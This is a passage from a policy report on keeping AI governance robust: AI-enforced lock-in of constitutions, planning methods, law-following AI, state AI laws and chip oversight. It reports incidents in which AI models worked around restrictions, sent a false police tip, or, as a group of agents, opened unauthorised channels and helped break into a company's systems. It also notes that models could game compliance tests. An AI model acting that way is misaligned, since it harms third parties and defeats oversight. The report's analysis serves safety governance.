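Within these assumptions, Finnveden and colleagues are confident that an institution could store its goals and survive disasters, and somewhat less confident about alignment and preventing drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve that by stopping all progress. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, setting aside the chance of meeting aliens. They focus on what people could build and say little about whether anyone would build it.

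### A constitution that enforces itself

MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that somebody fairly probably would. He imagines a single dominant power, such as a country, a company or an alliance, that wants to fix a constitution for ever. It could do so in four steps:

1. Train an AI system to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give that system control of the government, or make every military and police robot obey the constitution and consult the system when in doubt.
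3. Store copies of the system in many places.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that the working copies have not drifted.

He compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way. Each would need proof that all of the other's military and police AI systems were loyal to the treaty, which would require a reliable way to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings. Such treaties could prevent wars that neither side wants but that start because neither trusts the other's promises.

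A government wouldn't need all this technology at the start. It might first secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If, to use invented numbers, the government had a 95% chance of surviving each stage, it would have a 42% chance (0.95¹⁷) of surviving the 17 stages needed to pass a million years. If it instead faced the same 5% risk every ten years, it would have only about a 1% chance of lasting 900 years. The idea depends on the yearly risk halving at every stage. For constitutions, the yearly risk has fallen with age, but much more slowly.

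MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, and thinks most of the fall will come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking control. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. It would fall by about a third if there were a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing. It would also fall by about a third if a future that now has a 50% chance of going well, and otherwise goes badly, were certain to end the century with either a 79% or a 21% chance of going well. The estimate is a personal judgement, but these examples show that it is moderate and leaves most of the uncertainty in place.

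### Would rivals keep things changing?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Robin Hanson doubts that immortality leads to stable values or world domination. He points out that cities, nations and clubs can live indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it decays as programmers alter it. He thinks permanent lock-in would require one power to take over the world, and the only plausible route he sees in MacAskill's account is a single AI system that improves itself extremely fast, which he considers unlikely. He adds that even a winner on Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. Lock-in could still last a very long time before then.

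Karnofsky concedes that competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. But he thinks competition might still end if one country got far ahead, if the great powers divided up space, or if settlements in space were easy to defend. In the last case, whoever claimed a star system first might keep it indefinitely.

Whether one country could get far enough ahead depends on whether AI progress speeds up as AI improves. If two countries both become three times as capable each year and one has a year's lead, it stays three times as capable as the other. MacAskill expects progress to speed up, so he thinks a small lead could become decisive without the sudden jump that Hanson doubts.

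Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, object that no dominant institution has ever existed and that democracies have elections and separated powers partly to prevent one. They see no reason why groups with different values would agree to create one. Rivals who want a binding deal can already choose how long a contract or law will last, and it isn't clear why they would want one that lasts forever. This is a good reply to the idea that most of the world might agree to set up such an institution. It is much weaker if one country wins an AI race, since the winner wouldn't need the others' consent. History is also a poor guide because, as Finnveden and colleagues note, a world government has been technically possible only for a short time.

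A world government might also decay from within. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson describes how each change to a large software system makes its parts depend more on one another, until further changes become so difficult that the owner starts again from scratch. He suspects that laws, firms and empires decay in a similar way. Error correction would not prevent this, because the changes are deliberate. But a badly run government could still survive if it had no rivals to replace it.

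Hanson later became more worried about persistence. He has long promoted futarchy, a system in which people choose goals and use betting markets to choose the policies to reach them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he warns that a world government run this way, with the goal of preserving itself while pleasing its residents, might be quite effective at preventing rivals.

### New cases and old mistakes

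No founder can foresee every case. Suppose a constitution gives every adult one vote, and people later create AI systems that can reasonably claim to be adults. Goldstein and Salib point out that whoever could afford the most computing power might create the most voters. The founders' stored minds could rule on the question, but they would first have to learn about a world they had never seen, and their answer might depend on who explained it to them.

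If the copies kept disagreeing, Finnveden and colleagues say, a cautious institution could pick a safe compromise and keep its AI systems away from the arguments that caused the disagreement. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy or even technological progress. A power without rivals could do this, but a country that stopped developing technology while others continued would soon fall behind, so this answer to the objection also depends on dominance.

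Mistakes in the original text are a more serious problem, because a system that preserves a constitution perfectly also preserves its faults. Madison, one of the ghosts in MacAskill's example, owned slaves, and the constitution he helped write in 1787 required states to return people who had escaped from slavery. By 1860 the slave states had more than enough votes to block any amendment, and slavery ended only after a civil war. An AI system that enforced the constitution of 1787 would have been meant to prevent that kind of upheaval.

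### Would anyone choose it?

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may want to create an institution that they couldn't later change themselves. A dictator could also give up power or reconsider his views. MacAskill thinks this is possible but doubts that a dictator would reflect much, because nobody could make him listen to opposing views.

He also thinks rulers would have strong reasons to entrench themselves. During a very fast transition, they would want surveillance and tight control just to avoid disasters such as homemade bioweapons, and they could keep these powers afterwards. If medicine let them live for centuries, ordinary self-interest would lead them to plan that far ahead. Even well-intentioned people might think it reckless to leave the future open, because fascists could one day take over.

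Karnofsky adds that a society has to keep rejecting lock-in to avoid it, since one successful attempt may be enough to bring it about. If each of 50 successive governments had a 2% chance of choosing permanent lock-in, the chance that at least one did so would be 64%. People could lower that chance by making lock-in harder to choose, but a rule strong enough to bind every later government would itself be a form of lock-in. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox. Hanson's main criticism of MacAskill is that a central power strong enough to hold back competition, even to give people time to reflect, could easily become permanent.

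### Persistence as a danger

Lock-in lasting millions of years needs both reliable alignment and the end of serious competition, and neither is assured. But a much weaker version would still matter. A ruling party that used loyal AI police to stay in power for 200 years would outlast nearly every written constitution in history. It could do this without a world government if its neighbours could not or would not invade.

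Planners who rely on the lifespans of past institutions could therefore underestimate how long both good and bad institutions will last. A court that survives the transition might protect people's rights for far longer than any court has until now, and an unfair division of land or an unjust voting rule might last just as long. The features that became permanent would be those that powerful people favoured at the time, whether or not they had thought about them carefully.

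Goldstein and Salib are less worried about values becoming fixed, because markets can serve people well even when the people in them are selfish. They admit that this is less reassuring to anyone who thinks a good life is more than getting what one wants. Their view also depends on markets and elections continuing to work, and they argue that the power to remove bad rulers becomes more valuable as lock-in becomes easier. Finnveden and colleagues similarly see a case for institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Such an institution would rely on many of the same tools as a permanent dictatorship, including loyal AI systems and protection against rebellion, so its citizens would need to be sure that their votes could still change what the AI systems enforce.

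## How should alignment and governance plans use what is expected to last?

Plans for AI have to rely on existing courts, regulators and companies, because nobody can replace them all before the transition begins. But planners don't know which of these institutions will last, or whether the ones that do will still work as they should. Military planners had a similar problem when the Cold War ended, and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed a method for them that doesn't depend on predicting the future.

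### Assumption-based planning

The US Army had usually planned for one most likely future, which it extrapolated from current trends. That was reasonable while the Soviet Union seemed permanent. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, recommended starting from the plan itself and looking for what could break it, in five steps:

1. List the assertions about the future on which the plan rests.
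2. Find the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force the plan to change. It is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail during the period of the plan.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show an assumption is getting weaker.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make the assumption less likely to fail.
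5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure anyway.

Suppose an engineer designs an off switch for an AI system and assumes that people will control the power supply. This assumption is load-bearing because the switch would be useless if people lost that control. It is also vulnerable because a data centre could install its own generators and have an AI system run them. The first data centre to do so would be a signpost. A law requiring human operators at the generators would be a shaping action, and a second way to stop the system, such as chips that need regular permission to keep running, would be a hedge.

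The hardest assumptions to find are the ones nobody has written down. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 assumed the economy would keep booming. The head of planning seemed taken aback when Dewar's team pointed this out, and the stock market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn. In AI safety, the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that this hasn't happened. Any plan that counted on customers to insist on safety therefore needs another source of pressure.

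There is little hard evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove the value of a planning method, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. Planners who use it will also miss any assumption that none of them thinks of. But the method takes little effort, and Dewar expects it to help most in chaotic times, when planners have to make more assumptions.

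### When a plan needs ten things at once

A plan that depends on several assumptions works only if all of them hold. Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* puts the chance that ten assumptions all hold at 0.6% if each has a 60% chance. That figure applies only if the assumptions are independent. If they share a common cause, the chance that all of them hold can be very different.

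Suppose that a country's government has a 60% chance of continuing to function. If it does, each of the ten assumptions has a 95% chance of holding, and if it doesn't, each has a 7.5% chance. Each assumption still has a 60% chance overall, because 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.6. But the chance that all ten hold is now

0.6 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.4 × 0.075¹⁰ ≈ 0.36

which is about 60 times Kulveit's figure. The same correlation makes backups less useful. The table compares a plan that needs all ten assumptions with a plan that needs only one of three backups to work, where each backup also has a 60% chance.

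| How the assumptions are related | All ten hold | At least one of three backups works |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.6% | 94% |
| Mostly dependent on the government | 36% | 68% |
| Always hold or fail together | 60% | 60% |

Assumptions can also conflict with each other. If three assumptions each have a 40% chance of failing and tend to fail in different scenarios, there may be no scenario in which all three hold. Kulveit suspects that some economic forecasts have this problem. They treat AI as equipment that anyone can buy and copy, but also assume that AI's time is scarce enough to leave plenty of work for people.

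Knowing which assumptions depend on the same thing can help planners decide what to protect and which backups to build. If ten assumptions all depend on a functioning government, protecting that government does more good than protecting any one of the ten. A backup is most useful if it would fail for a different reason from the thing it replaces. For example, a second regulator in another country is a better backup than one under the same ministry, which would add little.

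### Choosing without a forecast

Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed a method called robust decision making. It looks for a robust plan, one that does reasonably well in many different futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one. The method uses models for insight rather than prediction, as RAND's combat modellers had done earlier. When British ships sailed for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptical colleagues challenged those modellers to predict how the war would go, and they declined because that was not what their models were for.

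In this method, the people making a decision first agree on their aims and options. Analysts then use a computer model to test each option in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for what the failures have in common. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* explains that the participants can use these results to improve the options and test them again, or to weigh whether an improvement is worth its cost.

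Robustness is often measured by regret, the gap between an option's score in a given future and the best score any option could have achieved there. The example below uses invented scores from 0 to 10 for the three scenarios from the start of this report.

| Rule for AI developers | Slow diffusion | Fast change under human direction | People lose control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reporting duties | 8 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
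| Duties that a regulator can update | 7 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Licences for every large AI project | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Updatable duties and an emergency power to stop a project | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose planners start with the first three rules. The updatable duties have the smallest maximum regret but are weakest in the scenario where people lose control. The planners therefore add an emergency power, which lowers the score by one point under slow diffusion but halves the largest regret. Someone who gave slow diffusion a probability of 80% and the other scenarios 15% and 5% would still prefer the fixed duties, which average 6.85 against 5.9 for the updatable duties with the emergency power. The robust choice suits people who don't trust their own probabilities that much, or who have to agree with others whose probabilities differ.

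A water company can simulate rainfall and demand quite well, but nobody has a comparable model of a society with AGI, so the scores this method produces for AI would be little more than opinions. The method is still useful for finding measures with low regret in every scenario, which RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls "no regret" investments. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States give priority to avoiding disaster and keeping its options open, whatever course AGI takes.

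### Training AI to follow the law

To decide what an AI system should do when its user wants something harmful, developers could write their own list of values or use rules that society already has. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should refuse to break a broad set of important laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when the person they work for orders it. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". They worry most about henchmen in government, because legal immunity often protects officials from being sued afterwards. A government staffed largely by henchmen could do things that human officials would refuse to do.

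*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the law of agency assumes someone acting for another person still has to obey the law, so an employee who commits fraud on the boss's orders has still committed fraud. O'Keefe and colleagues would adapt this old rule by putting similar duties directly on AI agents. This doesn't require giving the agents rights, such as the property rights Assadi favours.

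They prefer law to company values partly because of an incident in early 2024. Google had tried to make its Gemini image generator produce more diverse pictures, and when users asked for German soldiers of 1943, the generator produced racially diverse ones. Critics took this as a sign that a few companies were putting their own politics into AI. Law is at least made through a public process, and courts settle what it means, though this argument is much weaker in a dictatorship.

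Developers could train a law-following AI on a copy of today's laws, which would become outdated, or train it to look up and follow the laws in force at the time. The second approach suits a period of rapid change far better because it relies on the lawmaking process lasting but allows the laws themselves to change. However, it also gives whoever controls the law control over the AI.

### Unjust, contradictory and rewritten laws

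Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, treat law as a minimum standard of behaviour that other kinds of alignment should add to. They are clear that an AI system should not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, but they find other cases harder, such as a tax that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to change it. AI systems that chose which laws to follow could gradually weaken the rule of law, but systems that followed every law could enforce an injustice more thoroughly than human officials did.

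International human rights law could serve as a second limit on the AI, alongside domestic law. A national government can't rewrite it alone, so it would probably fail for different reasons than domestic law, which would make it a good backup. But human rights treaties are vague on many points, and somebody would still have to interpret them for the AI.

Perfect obedience would also cause trouble under good laws. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never breaks the speed limit, even in a medical emergency. Legislators write many rules expecting that people will sometimes break them. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that, for at least some laws, an AI agent should probably sometimes be allowed to do something it thinks might be illegal.

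Laws also conflict across borders. Yahoo's dispute in France involved only two countries, but an AI agent's developer might be in California, its servers in Ireland, its user in Brazil and an affected third party in Japan. Following the strictest of the four countries' laws would be safest legally, but it would let the most repressive government limit what everyone else could do.

The most serious threat comes from people in power who rewrite or reinterpret the law. The American president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a government AI agent could refuse to follow one. If the agent had to comply, a president might authorise an illegal act just by declaring it legal, but an agent that refused would be overruling an elected leader based on its own reading of the law.

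Courts could settle such disputes, but then a single judge might change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending these cases to three judges chosen at random from around the country. If 5% of judges would give a badly mistaken ruling, someone who could choose the judge would easily find one among the more than 600 federal trial judges. A random panel deciding by majority would have about a 0.7% chance of giving such a ruling, provided that the judges' mistakes were independent. The chance would be higher if one president had appointed most of the judges for their loyalty.

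AI systems might also help write the laws they have to follow. Kolt and colleagues compare this to an industry that captures its own regulator. They suggest limiting AI's part in lawmaking and ensuring people can still make the important decisions. That would be harder if legislators already relied on AI to tell them what a bill meant.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, a document describing how the model should behave, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In the much longer version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid damaging the structures that let a society discuss things, make decisions and govern itself. The two main examples of such damage are illegitimate concentrations of power and the loss of people's ability to think for themselves.

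The constitution's argument about power is similar to the one about the Moscow coup of 1991. People who seized power in the past needed help from soldiers, officials and employees, some of whom refused. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse too, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether someone's use of power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether they gained it by a fair process, whether courts or voters can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Claude should never do, whatever the argument.

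These checks do not depend on current law. The constitution says that existing laws might fail to prevent a dangerous concentration of power or change to allow one. In that case, Claude should consider what the checks were meant to protect people from. This handles such legal changes better than simple obedience would. But it leaves a private company to define legitimacy, and Kolt and colleagues complain that the public has little say in such documents.

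Bad lawmakers could misuse an AI that follows the law, just as a bad company could misuse one that follows the company's constitution. Developers could combine the two safeguards, so that a model refuses if either the law or its constitution forbids an action. Suppose the safeguards make errors independently. If each let through 20% of abuses, only 4% would get past both, but if each also wrongly blocked 5% of legitimate requests, the model would refuse almost 10% of them.

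### Rules a model has learned and rules it keeps

None of these designs helps if the model doesn't behave as its developer intended. Anthropic's report "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use", published on October 9, 2026, describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

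In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable" (Fortune, "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...", 2026). A person who knowingly gives the police false information can face criminal charges, so a law-following agent ought to refuse to do this kind of thing.

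These minor incidents show that a model can treat a restriction as an obstacle to its task, even though its developer asks it in a constitution to respect human oversight. They don't show that Claude would help with a coup. O'Keefe and colleagues expected something like this. They thought the main danger was that current training methods can't strongly guarantee that a model will obey the law, even when developers try to make it do so. A model could also learn to pass tests of legal behaviour while breaking the law in ways the tests don't detect.

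Groups of agents may behave worse than single ones. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a July incident in which about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation were supposed to work in isolation. They found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To learn about the evaluation, about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

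Training a model to follow the law is therefore best seen as a shaping action. It makes harmful behaviour less likely, but planners still need hedges that work when the training fails, such as restricting internet access, having people check logs, and holding the company accountable for what happened.

### Legal duties on companies

Törnberg points out that many human institutions rely on lasting identities and reputations, but people can copy, replace or reconfigure AI agents. If a court punished one copy, its owner could start another. He concludes that identifiable people or organisations should be accountable for what their agents do. Recent American laws take this approach, because a company has a name, a bank account and directors whom a court can summon.

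California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation.

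Both laws also borrow from much older law. Kolt and colleagues note that the laws cover conduct by AI models that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Legislators could use existing crimes instead of inventing a new list of harms for AI, and these acts are likely to stay illegal.

The thresholds are much less likely to last. SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations would need fewer than 4 × 10²⁴. If the original cost $1 billion to train, the new one would cost about $37 million at the same chip prices. A small company could then build the kind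 of model the law was meant to cover without reaching either threshold.

The thresholds are still sensible for now. The biggest spenders will probably keep building the most capable models first, so a regulator can learn about a danger in a large company's model before smaller companies can build models with the same danger. That gives legislators time to respond, though perhaps only a year or two.

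Fines depend on detection. A company gains by reporting an incident if

d × F > B

where d is the chance that the state would discover a hidden incident, F is the fine, and B is what the company would save by hiding it. With a 10% chance of discovery and a $1 million fine, a company would expect to lose $100,000 by staying silent. If a public scandal would cost it $10 million in sales, even certain detection wouldn't make the fine large enough. Companies may report anyway to protect their reputations or because an employee might tell the regulator, so protecting those employees could matter more than raising the fine.

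### When rules help more than intelligence

AI companies might argue that better models will make such rules unnecessary. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) tested a related question on groups of AI models. In one task, the group had to pick the right answer out of 12 using 16 clues, and no member saw all of them. One rule gave four copies of a small model a different set of four clues each, checked their notes against the clues and put the results in a shared table. With this rule, the small model beat one almost nine times its size by 58 percentage points, though the larger model had the same clues and the same number of attempts. When the rule was incomplete and left out many of the decisive clues, the small model's success rate fell from 100% to 26%.

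Stronger models sometimes didn't need the rules. In three other tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better with working rules than with deliberately broken ones, because it could do the same reasoning itself. Another advanced model, DeepSeek V3.2, still gained a lot from the working rules.

Han also simulated agents that could lie for their own benefit. Inspecting 10% of their reports raised the group's accuracy from about 27% to 54%. But when inspectors couldn't tell whether a report was false, punishments made no difference, however harsh. This result is almost built into the simulation, since inspectors could punish only the lies they could detect. When Han gave real language models a similar choice, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so the experiment couldn't show whether inspections deter them.

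Rules that help AI systems reason may become unnecessary as the systems improve, but rules that let people check what a system did are more likely to stay useful, because more intelligent systems aren't necessarily more honest. The RAISE Act's penalties will achieve little unless New York can find out what happens inside AI companies.

### Oversight through chips

Computer chips are easier to check than software. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments could use chips to oversee AI: large data centres are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell to particular buyers, officials can count chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

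A government could require chip sellers and data centres to report their largest customers. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss chips that would run only AI agents certified as law-following, much as an iPhone installs only the apps that Apple allows. A rule requiring such chips could take effect within a few years if computing capacity keeps growing at its recent pace, since today's chips would soon be a small part of the total.

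The first three reasons should hold for as long as the most capable AI needs large data centres. The fourth is already weakening. TechNode's "DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips" (2026) reports that Huawei's chips now handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. China still has far less computing power than the United States, but American control over sales would matter less if Huawei could meet Chinese demand. Better methods would also let people do more with fewer chips, which is why Sastry and colleagues wanted governments to regularly review which chips they control.

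Certified chips would also give great power to whoever issues the certificates. A government could use the same mechanism to switch off its opponents' AI systems while keeping its own running. Requiring agreement from several independent bodies would reduce this risk, but stopping a dangerous system would then take longer.

### Rules that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. It protects people from an outdated or oppressive rule that would otherwise become permanent. But legislators' decision to renew a law may depend more on who benefits from it than on how well it works. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress later made 14 of them permanent. The American ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

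A law is also more likely to lapse the more times it must be renewed. If a law expires every five years and each renewal has an 80% chance of success, it has only a 41% chance of surviving four renewals. A review clause avoids this problem by requiring officials to reconsider the law while keeping it in force until someone changes it. SB 53 has such a clause, which requires a state agency to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers.

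The choice between a sunset clause and a review clause should depend on whether it would be worse to keep a rule too long or to lose it too early. A sunset clause is better for powers that a government could abuse, such as AI surveillance or an emergency power to seize data centres. A review clause is better for basic duties that companies would like to see disappear, such as reporting incidents.

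Either kind of clause can take effect too late if it runs on a fixed schedule. If a century's worth of technological progress happened in a decade, a review every five years would be like one every 50 years at the normal pace. Legislators could instead tie reviews to signposts. For instance, a review could begin whenever a developer below the revenue threshold built a model as good as the previous year's best.

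### The RAISE Act, assumption by assumption

The RAISE Act would still work if some of its assumptions stopped being true. For example, New York has put oversight in its Department of Financial Services, but the Act would work just as well if the state moved oversight to another department with the same staff and powers. The table lists six assumptions that the Act does depend on.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
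|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most dangerous models come from companies with over $500 million in revenue | Cheaper training lets small developers catch up | A smaller developer matches last year's best models | Let the regulator add developers whose models are very capable | Strengthen defences against AI-assisted attacks |
| Developers notice serious incidents quickly | Nobody checks what a model did on outside systems | Victims discover incidents before developers do | Require developers to keep logs and check them | Let victims and other companies report incidents |
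| The state can check what developers report | Inspectors lack access or can't understand the evidence | Leaks reveal problems that official reports left out | Add independent audits | Restrict what unchecked models may control |
| Penalties matter to developers | Hiding an incident saves more than the fine costs | A company pays a fine and repeats the violation | Tie fines to revenue | Let courts suspend the use of a model |
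| The Act stays in force | Congress or a federal court overrides state AI laws | A bill to override them advances in Congress | Draft the Act to withstand likely legal challenges | Put the same duties into insurance and purchasing contracts |
| Managers can control their own AI systems | AI systems do the work and managers can't overrule them | A company tries to stop a system and fails | Test shutdown procedures regularly | Give people outside the company a way to cut the power |

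The Philadelphia case is already a signpost for the second assumption. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but even a short deadline doesn't help if the developer takes two months to notice the incident. If the deadline runs only from discovery, a company that rarely checks its logs would also have more time to report than one that checks them daily. Illinois has taken one of the shaping actions for the third assumption by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI," 2026).

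A company that avoided one of the New York, California and Illinois laws would still have to obey the other two, but all three are vulnerable to federal action. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a single act of Congress could override them all. Contracts are a better hedge because they would fail for a different reason. Without the state laws, an insurer could still refuse to cover a company that didn't report its incidents, though insurers might drop that condition to win business.

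The sixth assumption matters most, even if it is unlikely to fail soon. If managers couldn't control their own systems, they might not learn of an incident, their reports might be wrong, and a fine would change nothing, so most of the other assumptions would fail too. The hedge against this has to be ready in advance, because the tools needed in a crisis take a long time to develop, as RAND reports from its work on AGI generally. A state that wanted a reliable way to cut a data centre's power would have to build it, decide who may use it and test it while the company's managers could still cooperate.
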